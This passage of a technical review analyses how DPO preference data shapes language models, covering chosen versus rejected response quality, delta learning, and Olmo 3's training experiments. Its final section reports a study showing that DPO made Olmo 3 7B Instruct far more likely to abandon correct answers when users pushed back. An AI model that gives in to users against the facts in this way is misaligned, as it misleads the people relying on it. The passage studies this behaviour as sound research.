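The formula follows from the odds that DPO trains the policy to predict. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, and $a$ and $b$ occur together in a pair, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$ to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The policy's prediction depends on the difference between the implicit rewards of $a$ and $b$. It is right for every pair when each response's implicit reward equals $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant. Solving this equation for the policy gives the formula.

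The result holds without the Bradley–Terry model, but it assumes unlimited data and a policy that can assign any set of probabilities. Shared parameters can keep a real model from reaching the optimum. The independence assumption fits the delta learning data well, since two models answered each prompt separately and the larger model's answer was always chosen. It fits less well when both responses come from the same batch of scored samples, because the rejected response then can't outscore the chosen one.

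Pan and colleagues draw their main conclusion from a special case. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and the optimum is $\pi_w$. The trained policy then reproduces the chosen responses, and Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect much better.

The same formula gives a different answer when the rejected responses change. Suppose answers to a prompt are bad, fair or good, with scores of 3, 6 and 9. The table uses $\beta = 1$.

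| Distribution | Bad | Fair | Good | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses, $\pi_w$ | 20% | 50% | 30% | 6.3 |
| Rejected responses, $\pi_l$ | 50% | 40% | 10% | 4.8 |
| Reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 10% | 40% | 50% | 7.2 |
| Optimum with these pairs | 2% | 24.5% | 73.5% | 8.1 |
| Optimum if the rejected responses come from the reference policy | 20% | 50% | 30% | 6.3 |

The chosen responses are worse than what the model already writes, as in delta learning. But good answers are three times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and bad answers are less than half as common. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by these ratios, which makes it better than both the chosen responses and the reference policy. If the rejected responses come from the reference policy instead, the ratios compare the chosen responses with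 the model's own, which are better, so training makes the model worse.

Weak chosen responses help when the rejected ones are even weaker, which is the case Geng and colleagues studied. They hurt when the rejected ones are the model's own better answers, and Pan and colleagues built their argument on that case.

The example refutes the claim that the average chosen response is a ceiling, but not the claim that the best one is. The trained policy beats the average by making good answers more likely, and those answers were already in the data. A response that appears only among the rejected ones gets a probability of zero, and the ratio is undefined for a response that appears in neither set. Beating the best individual response requires generalisation of the kind seen in the headings experiment.

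The formula also predicts the size of the change poorly. Pan and colleagues trained with $\beta = 0.1$, which raises the ratios to the tenth power. In the example, more than 99.9% of answers would then be good with the weak pairs. With rejected responses from the reference policy, 96% would be bad, far worse than the chosen responses themselves. Real training changes the model much less than either figure implies. The formula sometimes gets even the direction wrong. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model writes better responses than the 14-billion one, so the formula predicts that training Tülu to prefer the larger model's responses should have improved it, but Geng and colleagues found that this made Tülu worse.

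### Rejecting the model's own fresh samples

In the third result, the chosen responses stay fixed while the rejected ones come from the current policy, sampled afresh as training goes on. Pan and colleagues show that DPO then comes close to SFT on the chosen responses:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;\approx\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

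DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the policy ranks it, and early in training every weight is close to one half. Pushing down one of the policy's own samples raises the probability of everything else. These effects cancel exactly when averaged over all the responses the policy might have sampled, leaving only the upward push on the chosen responses. The small differences between the weights add the KL penalty.

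This proof lets responses share parameters, so it applies to real language models more directly than the coverage theorem does. Its weakness is that it assumes the weights stay near one half, which requires $\beta$ times the change in log-likelihood to be small. A long chosen response can easily gain 20 units of log-likelihood during training. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the rejected response's log-likelihood doesn't change, the approximation gives that pair a weight of zero, while the true weight is 0.12.

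The formula for the optimum leads to the same place. Setting $\pi_l$ equal to the trained policy and solving gives

$$\pi \;\propto\; \pi_w^{\,1/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)},$$

a blend of the chosen distribution and the reference policy that lies very close to the chosen distribution when $\beta$ is small. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy ends up with 19% bad, 49% fair and 32% good answers, and a mean score of 6.4. Here the chosen responses really do set the level.

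The restriction to fixed chosen responses is important because, in Pan and colleagues' setting, the model's own answer is always the rejected one, however good it is. When Tajwar and colleagues trained on new samples, they scored them with a reward model, so a good sample could become the chosen response.

### Changing one half of the pair

Pan and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, as Geng and colleagues did. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers. They gathered five responses to each prompt from several sources and used a reward model with 27 billion parameters to sort them into Best, High, Medium, Low and Worst. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three training runs.

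| Chosen over rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Low over Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Medium over Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| High over Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Best over Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best over Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best over Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best over High | 33.6 | 19.6 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from Low to Best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from High to Worst added only 2.9. The rejected responses had a smaller effect even though their average reward score varied more, covering a range of 5.3 points against 4.0 for the chosen ones.

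But when the rejected response stays the same, a better chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two. Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback to separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap.

| Chosen responses | Mean chosen score | Mean gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| Set A, with better rejected responses | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
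| Set B | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Set C | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Set C, with worse rejected responses | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Set D | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Sets A and B have almost the same gap, and so do C and D. Improving the chosen responses added 8.7 points between A and B and 7.1 between C and D. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same added only 1.4 and 0.8 points, which is hard to tell from chance on a test with 805 prompts.

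These results are good evidence that chosen responses matter more than rejected ones on this kind of data. They fit Geng and colleagues' finding that a wider gap stops helping beyond some point, since even the narrow gaps here may be past it. The gap can still help decide which pairs to keep. Lee and colleagues ranked their mathematics pairs by the difference in reasoning quality, and training on the top 5,000 matched or beat training on all 16,500.

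Pan and colleagues describe the chosen response as "effectively setting a knowledge ceiling", but their experiments do not establish that. They show that the result rises with the quality of the chosen response, which would be true with or without a ceiling. Finding a ceiling would require comparing the trained model's responses with the chosen responses to the same prompts, and Pan and colleagues report no such comparison. Training on even the Low-over-Worst pairs from UltraFeedback doubled the win rate, from 12.7 to 25.8.

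Geng and colleagues' results from the same starting model weaken the case for a ceiling. Training on their best weak pairs raised its AlpacaEval 2 score to 36.1, about twice the score of the model that wrote the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues got almost exactly the same score from their best pairs, but the comparison is rough because Geng and colleagues used more than six times as many prompts.

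The results on other tests are less consistent. With UltraFeedback, grade-school mathematics scores rose from 76.8 before training to between 78.6 and 80.8, whatever the pairing. Every pairing from Open Assistant 2 lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests how well it follows precise instructions. Low over Worst lowered that score from 74.3 to 66.5.

To check their third result, Pan and colleagues compared SFT on the Best responses with DPO that used the same responses as chosen and the model's own samples as rejected. On AlpacaEval 2, SFT scored 35.8 and DPO scored 37.6 when trained on UltraFeedback, and they scored 18.7 and 19.0 when trained on Open Assistant 2. Scores on the other four tests differed by less than one point. These results fit the theory well, and Claim A is close to true in this setting because copying the best responses gave most of the benefit.

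It is less true of ordinary DPO, where the Worst responses evidently added something that the Best ones alone did not. DPO on Best-over-Worst pairs scored about the same as SFT on AlpacaEval 2 (36.5 against 35.8), but higher on MMLU (64.8 against 61.6), IFEval (77.4 against 74.1) and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (62.2 against 57.1).

A last experiment shows that the source of a response can matter as well as its quality. For 10% of the UltraFeedback prompts, Pan and colleagues sampled eight responses from the starting model and put the highest-scoring one into the existing pair. This raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4, a bigger change than any they got by varying the quality of the rejected responses. When the chosen responses were weaker, adding the samples raised the win rate by at most two points. The paper's text describes the new samples as rejected responses, but its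 algorithm also lets a sample replace the chosen response if it scores higher, so better chosen responses may account for part of the gain.

### Best against worst, with up to 400 samples

If the chosen response determines the result, sampling more responses and choosing a better one should improve the model. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this on two versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, one fine-tuned by the researchers and one by the model's developer. They had each model answer UltraFeedback prompts, scored the responses with a reward model, and used DPO to train the model to prefer its own highest-scoring response over its lowest-scoring one.

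Sampling more responses per prompt did not reliably help. Llama 3 8B Instruct won 23.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 before training. After training, it won 45.2% with five samples per prompt and 46.9% with 20, but only 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The chosen responses kept improving as the number of samples grew, but the lowest-scoring responses got worse, which was enough to cancel the benefit.

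To find a better pairing, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 samples per prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores. They picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. They then trained all four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 trained models. None did worse than the model it started from. The best results generally came from pairing the highest-scoring response, or the one near $\mu + 2\sigma$, as chosen with the one near $\mu - 2\sigma$ as rejected.

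A follow-up on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 400 samples per prompt gave the same pattern. The table shows length-controlled win rates.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: $\mu + 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4 | – |

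When the highest-scoring response is always chosen, the win rate ranges from 28.4 to 49.1 depending only on the rejected response, but it barely changes when the rejected response scores between $\mu - 2\sigma$ and $\mu$. This largely reconciles the two studies. Within a broad middle range, the choice of rejected response makes little difference, as Pan and colleagues found, but the win rate is clearly lower when the rejected response is almost as good as the chosen one or is the worst of hundreds.

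The right-hand column also counts against Claim A. Pairs without the highest-scoring response worked about as well as pairs with it, as long as the rejected response was suitable.

It is not clear why the very worst responses make poor negatives. The formula for the DPO optimum does not predict it. Let $F$ be the share of the model's responses that score below a given one. If the best and the worst of $N$ samples were independent draws, the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ would be

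$$\left(\frac{F}{1-F}\right)^{N-1},$$

which favours better responses more and more strongly as $N$ grows. The decline must therefore come from something that the formula leaves out, such as limited data. As $N$ grows, the pairs contain fewer and fewer ordinary responses, a problem that Pukdee and colleagues identified for reward models.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that overfitting is the cause. Best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six pairings they tracked, but not the best model. They also argue mathematically that the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with $N$ until the loss provides almost no training signal. That argument puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which uses only the policy's likelihoods, so it does not explain the result.

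The paper recommends choosing the best of all $N$ samples and rejecting the worst of five random ones. Under this rule, performance mostly rose as $N$ went from 5 to 200, and it levelled off with a second reward model. The paper describes the worst of five as a proxy for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but for normally distributed scores it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The rule probably works because that is still in the part of the table where results barely change. The gains also require many more samples. Rejecting the $\mu - 2\sigma$ response with 400 samples per prompt gave 49.1, while other researchers had already reported 48.2 for the same model with five samples per prompt.

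Pairing the best response with the worst is not a mistake when there are few samples, because the worst of four is on average only one standard deviation below the mean. The developers of the LLM-jp-4 models sampled four responses to each prompt, had a judge model score them, and paired the highest with the lowest (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). They also dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not learn to simply write longer answers.

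### Where the rejected responses come from

Pan and colleagues measured the quality of rejected responses. In code and mathematics, where a rejected answer is simply wrong, researchers have found large differences between sources of wrong answers.

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write programs. They first trained the models on about 76,000 correct solutions by GPT-4o, then used DPO on another 24,248 problems. In every pair, the chosen response was a correct GPT-4o solution and the rejected one failed at least one test. They varied only which model wrote the rejected program.

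Cai and colleagues found that using smaller models' failures as the rejected responses worked better than using the trained model's own failures in all 18 combinations they tried. The model's own failures are a common choice because they are thought to be the mistakes it most needs to unlearn. When they gradually replaced a 14-billion-parameter model's own failures with those of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the larger model's success rate on new problems rose from 59.7% to 63.3%. Generating the smaller models' failures took between 0.9% and 50% of the computation needed to generate the trained model's own.

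They then broke the rejected programs down to see which part of them was useful:

- Random gibberish of the same length added almost nothing to plain SFT on the chosen solutions, except for the smallest model.
- Wrong programs taken from other problems beat gibberish at every model size, by up to 1.3 points.
- The same mismatched programs with their tokens shuffled still beat gibberish, by up to 0.7 points.

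Part of the benefit therefore does not depend on the specific mistake in a rejected program. But a rejected response has to resemble a real attempt, which is another argument against Claim A.

Cai and colleagues also found that rejected programs worked better when the reference policy assigned them lower probability. To test this directly, they took eight wrong programs per problem from a single source and selected either likely or unlikely ones. They kept only problems where the likely and unlikely programs passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, training with unlikely ones gave a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for likely ones.

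They explain that a near miss shares most of its features with a correct solution. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number is obviously wrong, and rejecting it teaches the model the right contrast. A program that returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, fails only when every number is negative. Rejecting it also makes the model less likely to look for the maximum, which is the correct approach.

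The formula for the DPO optimum suggests another interpretation. When $\pi_l$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, DPO can do little more than copy the chosen responses, and a model's own failures are close to this case. Failures by a smaller model add information about what worse programs look like.

This finding seems to contradict the squeezing effect, which makes it risky to push down unlikely responses. One possible reason doing so caused no harm here is the earlier round of SFT on GPT-4o's correct solutions. After that, the most likely response, which gains the most probability from squeezing, may well have been a correct program.

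Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, seem to advise the opposite. Their method keeps several candidate responses for each prompt and tends to use those with the highest implicit reward as the rejected responses. These hard negatives give a larger training signal because DPO updates the policy more strongly when the rejected response has a higher implicit reward than the chosen one. The method beat earlier ones on standard benchmarks.

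Cai and colleagues' recommendation depends on how likely a response is under the reference policy, while Chen, Liu and colleagues' depends on how much its likelihood has risen during training, as measured by the implicit reward. Every implicit reward is zero at the start of training, so the second method initially picks at random among the candidates. A response that was unlikely at first and has become more likely would suit both recommendations.

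### Prompts and labels

The best response in a dataset also depends on the prompt, because selection can't find an excellent answer to a question that leaves out the information needed to answer it. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts by how clear, complete and answerable they were, then had a Llama 3 8B model answer each one several times. Clearer prompts raised the scores of both the best and worst responses.

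They rewrite weak prompts before generating any training data. The model writes two responses to each prompt, and if the lower of their scores falls below a threshold, GPT-4o criticises the prompt and revises it, up to three times. With DPO on 32,000 prompts, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 11.9% to 18.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 13.0% to 14.6% for Mistral 7B. Discarding weak prompts instead of rewriting them lowered the Llama model's win rate to 9.0%. Human raters judged that 88.4% of the revised prompts kept the original task.

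Because better prompts improved both halves of the pair, the experiment does not show which half produced the gain. The size of the gain also depended on which reward model assigned the chosen and rejected labels. With a second reward model, rewriting raised the Llama model's win rate by about two points instead of seven.

Existing datasets have label problems too. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) re-scored five public preference datasets with a reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data, the chosen response got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of these disagreements are probably the reward model's errors, and others involve nearly identical responses. But the paper's mixture of good prompts and clearly ordered pairs from all five datasets was 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data and trained better models.

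Mislabelled pairs make the chosen and rejected distributions more alike, which weakens the signal DPO learns from their ratio. They also make a ceiling harder to define, because the "chosen" response may not be the better one in up to three out of ten pairs.

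## Olmo 3: weak-pair data in a full training pipeline, and what else it taught the model

Developers can avoid a judge's labelling errors by dropping the judge and always preferring the larger model's response, as in the delta learning experiments. Ai2 did this at full scale for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters released in late 2025. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage of the training in *Olmo 3*. Ai2 also published the data, so other researchers have been able to look for side effects.

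The family's two main branches are Olmo 3 Think, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Ai2 trained both with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks each answer, for example by running the model's code or comparing its result with the known one.

In the Think models' preference data, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response to each of 200,000 prompts, and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Ai2 used only these two models because the UltraFeedback method needs a varied pool of models, and few open models show their reasoning. Ai2 filtered the chosen responses but not the rejected ones, because a wrong answer can still provide a useful contrast. The Instruct data has about 260,000 pairs. It combines pairs that the same two models wrote with reasoning turned off, pairs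 that GPT-4.1 judged, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

### Copying hurt and contrast helped

Ai2 compared SFT and DPO on the Think data, starting from a development version of the 7B model that had already been through SFT.

| Model | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, chosen | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
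| Qwen3 0.6B, rejected | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 7B before | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

SFT on the chosen responses lowered all ten scores, while DPO, which contrasted the same responses with much worse ones, raised seven. This counts against Claim A. However, training Olmo to prefer Qwen3 32B's responses over Qwen3 0.6B's lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, even though the larger model beat the smaller one by 25 points on that test.

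Qwen3 32B, the source of the chosen responses, scored about 13 points higher than the model under training, so these responses were not weak in the sense of the original delta learning experiments. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the responses were weaker than Olmo's earlier SFT data, much of which came from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They did not test this explanation, and a change in the style of reasoning might also have caused the damage. Either way, the trained 7B model still scored 10 points below Qwen3 32B, so the experiment is not evidence against the ceiling claim.

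The 32B Instruct model is more informative, because it started closer to Qwen3 32B's level.

| Test | Qwen3 32B without reasoning | Olmo 32B Instruct after SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 27.9 | 12.7 | 35.2 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 23.4 | 15.5 | 33.3 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 80.4 | 69.0 | 82.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended instructions) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 |
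| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.8 | 79.0 | 81.9 |

DPO raised the model from below Qwen3 32B to above it on nine of 20 tests. This suggests that a model can surpass the main source of its chosen responses, though other models also contributed chosen responses through the GPT-judged pairs. Ai2 built the Instruct models on the Think models' SFT stage, so the Instruct models had already trained on long worked solutions. The 32B Think model scored 73.5 on AIME 2024 after SFT. Some of the gain in mathematics may therefore come from DPO restoring an ability the model already had, which would contradict Claim B but not Claim C.

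### Making the rejected responses worse

Ai2 also compared sources of preference data for the Instruct model, again with a 7B development version. It first tried to update the judged data from OLMo 2, its previous model family, by using a better judge and stronger models.

| Preference data | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 preference data | 55.5 |
| New judged pairs from stronger models | 55.4 |
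| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-scored response rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 |

The stronger models brought no improvement at first. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that nearly every response was good, which left little difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Adding weak models and rejecting the worst response fixed this. Rejecting the worst response changed only the rejected half of each pair and added 1.1 points, a modest effect of the size expected from Pan and colleagues' work.

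Combining both kinds of pair worked best, but about 70% of the gain over the Qwen3 pairs alone came from one test, BigBenchHard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The other eight scores rose by about one point on average.

In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. To stop the Instruct models from becoming long-winded, Ai2 removed chat and multi-turn pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the 7B model performed better after reinforcement learning, probably because shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed at that stage.

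### A better start for reinforcement learning

Many developers of reasoning models skip preference training and go straight from SFT to reinforcement learning. Ai2 tested whether DPO was worth including by running 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7B Think model with and without a DPO stage beforehand.

| Training | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
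| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 |

DPO alone did slightly better than RLVR alone, and most of its lead remained after the reinforcement learning that followed. The scores come from single runs, and some of the tests are noisy. The DPO version kept its advantage on AlpacaEval, which RLVR did not improve, but models trained with and without DPO ended up about level on OMEGA, which the reinforcement learning targeted directly.

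Ettinger and colleagues also measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the DPO model had a higher pass@k than the SFT model at every $k$ up to 32, although its answers were less varied. They conclude that DPO expanded what the model could solve, rather than just making it more reliable on problems it could already solve in a few tries. This is some evidence against Claim C, but the SFT model might have found the same answers with a few hundred tries instead of 32.

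### One pair of models or many

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* reported much less favourable results for size-labelled pairs. The researchers kept the prompts from OLMo 2 1B's judged preference data and had five pairs of models write new responses. The table shows how training on each dataset changed the scores of OLMo2-1B-SFT, which averaged 38.75 on four tests before this training.

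| Preference data | Average change | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: many models and a judge | +4.80 | +7.79 | +6.29 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 | +1.08 | +1.21 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 | +0.24 | +1.29 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 | −0.48 | −0.45 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 | −1.08 | +0.91 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 | −1.32 | −0.45 |
| Average of the five pairs | −0.14 | −0.31 | +0.50 |

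All these pairs had chosen responses from a model larger than the one under training, so good chosen responses were clearly not enough.

The paper's explanation is that two models differ in habits as well as in quality. Take some surface feature, such as bullet points, and let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of chosen and rejected responses that have it. Someone who guesses the label from this feature alone, and tosses a coin when both responses have it or neither does, will be right with probability

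$$\text{Acc} = \frac12 + \frac{|p_c - p_r|}{2}.$$

Suppose that the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 20%, independently of each other. Only the chosen response has them in $0.7 \times 0.8 = 56\%$ of pairs, and only the rejected one in $0.3 \times 0.2 = 6\%$. The remaining 38% are ties, and a coin flip is right for half of them. The total is 56% + 19% = 75%, which matches the formula. The proof assumes independence, but the result holds without it, because the first share minus the second is always $p_c - p_r$.

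The same formula applies to useful features. If the larger model answers correctly 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, correctness also predicts the label 75% of the time. DPO training on these labels then favors bullet points as much as correct answers, and bullet points are easier to learn.

Averages over the whole dataset can hide such a bias. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of mathematics answers and 10% of essays, and the smaller model does the reverse. On an even mix of prompts, both average 50%, so the formula gives 50%, which is chance. But within each type of prompt it gives 90%, and a policy can exploit this because the prompt is part of its input.

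Adding data from other models can help because the models' habits partly cancel, but more data from the same two models does not, since the habits stay the same. If a second pair of models had the opposite rates of bullet points, 20% for chosen responses and 70% for rejected ones, and supplied half the data, bullet points would not predict which response was chosen in the combined data. Habits that better models generally share, such as writing longer answers, do not cancel this way.

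The data did contain shortcuts of this kind. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while the chosen response was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. Responses in the OLMo 2 pairs were almost equal in length but differed in formatting. On grade-school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using 11 formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, could tell chosen from rejected responses fairly well for one OLMo 2 pair and perfectly for another pair of models.

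None of this proves that the shortcuts caused the poor results. During training, models ranked the single-pair responses correctly much more often than the original ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign of shortcuts, but a wide gap in quality would also make the ranking easier. They also did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, which they considered impractical on such a varied dataset.

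Instead, they tested the proposed remedy. They collected responses from nine models across several families, sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark scores, and always marked the response from the higher tier as preferred. The table shows average changes on seven tests.

| Trained model | Average single pair | Best single pair | Nine models, no judge | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
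| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.32 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.64 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The nine-model data beat the average single pair for three of the four trained models, but it beat the best single pair for only two. Most of the benefit was on IFEval, where Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points. Changing the pool also changed the quality of the responses and the gaps between them, so diversity may not explain all of the benefit. Three of the four trained models still gained less than half as much from the nine-model data as from the original data, which suggests that the judge contributes something beyond diversity.

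Ai2's own comparison suggests the opposite. Its 7B model gained 5.7 points from training on pairs that prefer a Qwen3 32B response to a Qwen3 0.6B response, and 3.6 from the OLMo 2 preference data. The 1B model gained 0.67 points from the Qwen3 pairs and 4.80 from the OLMo 2 data. The two studies used different prompts and tests, but their results on instruction-following agree. In Ai2's experiment, the Qwen3 pairs lowered the IFEval score from 83.2 to 78.6, while the OLMo 2 data raised it to 84.5.

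Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since most of the models trained in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* were smaller than the 7B and 8B models that Ai2 and Geng and colleagues improved. But Mistral 7B and two other models of similar size also did poorly when trained to prefer Qwen3 4B responses over Qwen3 0.6B responses. The learning rate mattered too. Training on single-pair data at a rate of $10^{-6}$ often caused severe damage, so the researchers also tried much lower rates. This made the test fairer, but at the lowest rates a model may barely change in 1,000 steps, which could explain why so many of the differences are close to zero. The results show that single-pair data is fragile, but they don't show that it always fails.

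### Giving in to the user

A shortcut can be harder to notice than a bullet point. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that DPO made Olmo 3 7B Instruct much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

They asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models in the study could answer correctly. After the model answered correctly, the user pushed back with one of 11 messages, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook disagrees. The *sycophantic agreement rate* is the share of these exchanges in which the model switched to a wrong answer. It was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning.

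The rise did not occur under every kind of pressure. When the user named a specific wrong option, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and the DPO model did so 96.7% of the time.

To find the source, Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model on each main part of the preference data separately. The GPT-judged pairs raised the rate of sycophantic agreement to 21.1%, and the pairs with Qwen3 32B's response chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's raised it to 38.1%. They then trained 15 more models on the same prompts, using responses from other pairs of models in the Qwen3, Llama and OLMo 2 families. The table shows some of the resulting rates in per cent.

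| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model | Rejected model | Olmo after DPO (12.5 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 14B over 0.6B | 5.3 | 0.6 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B over Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9 | 24.2 | 22.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |
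| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | 0.6 |

Before training on the original pair, Olmo was slightly less sycophantic than the model that wrote the chosen responses. Afterward, it was almost three times as sycophantic as that model. The ceiling claim therefore fails for a bad trait as well as for good ones. However, the models trained on Llama or OLMo 2 responses stayed below their chosen model's sycophancy rate.

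The ratio between the rates at which the two source models give in explains the trained models' rates better than either source rate alone. If $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates for the chosen and rejected models, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). Qwen3 32B gives in only 13.6% of the time, but that is about 23 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Llama 3.1 8B gives in far more often than Qwen3 32B, but less than twice as often as the model it was paired with.

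Pan and colleagues' formula for the DPO optimum contains the same kind of ratio. If the pairs had included such exchanges and $\beta$ were 1, the formula would multiply the probability of giving in by $13.6/0.6$ and that of standing firm by $86.4/99.4$, then rescale the two to sum to 1. This would raise the probability of giving in from 12.5% to about 79%. The actual rise was smaller. The formula does not strictly apply, because the training data had almost no exchanges of this kind.

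The relation also has exceptions. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, so preferring its responses should have lowered Olmo's rate a little. Instead, the rate doubled, and reversing the pair halved it. Some other difference between larger and smaller models must contribute. The OLMo 2 results do favour the sycophancy explanation, because the smaller model there was more sycophantic and preferring its responses led to the higher rate.

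Reversing the original Qwen3 pair lowered the rate to 0.6%, but it is not a good fix. It trained the model to prefer the responses of a far weaker model, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 56.3% to 39.3%. Part of that drop came from wordy answers that hit a length limit before naming an option.

Blank and colleagues got a similar result with a different starting model. Training on the judged data that Ai2 originally used for Tülu 3 lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. DPO on new responses to the same prompts, written by Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, raised it to 27.0%.

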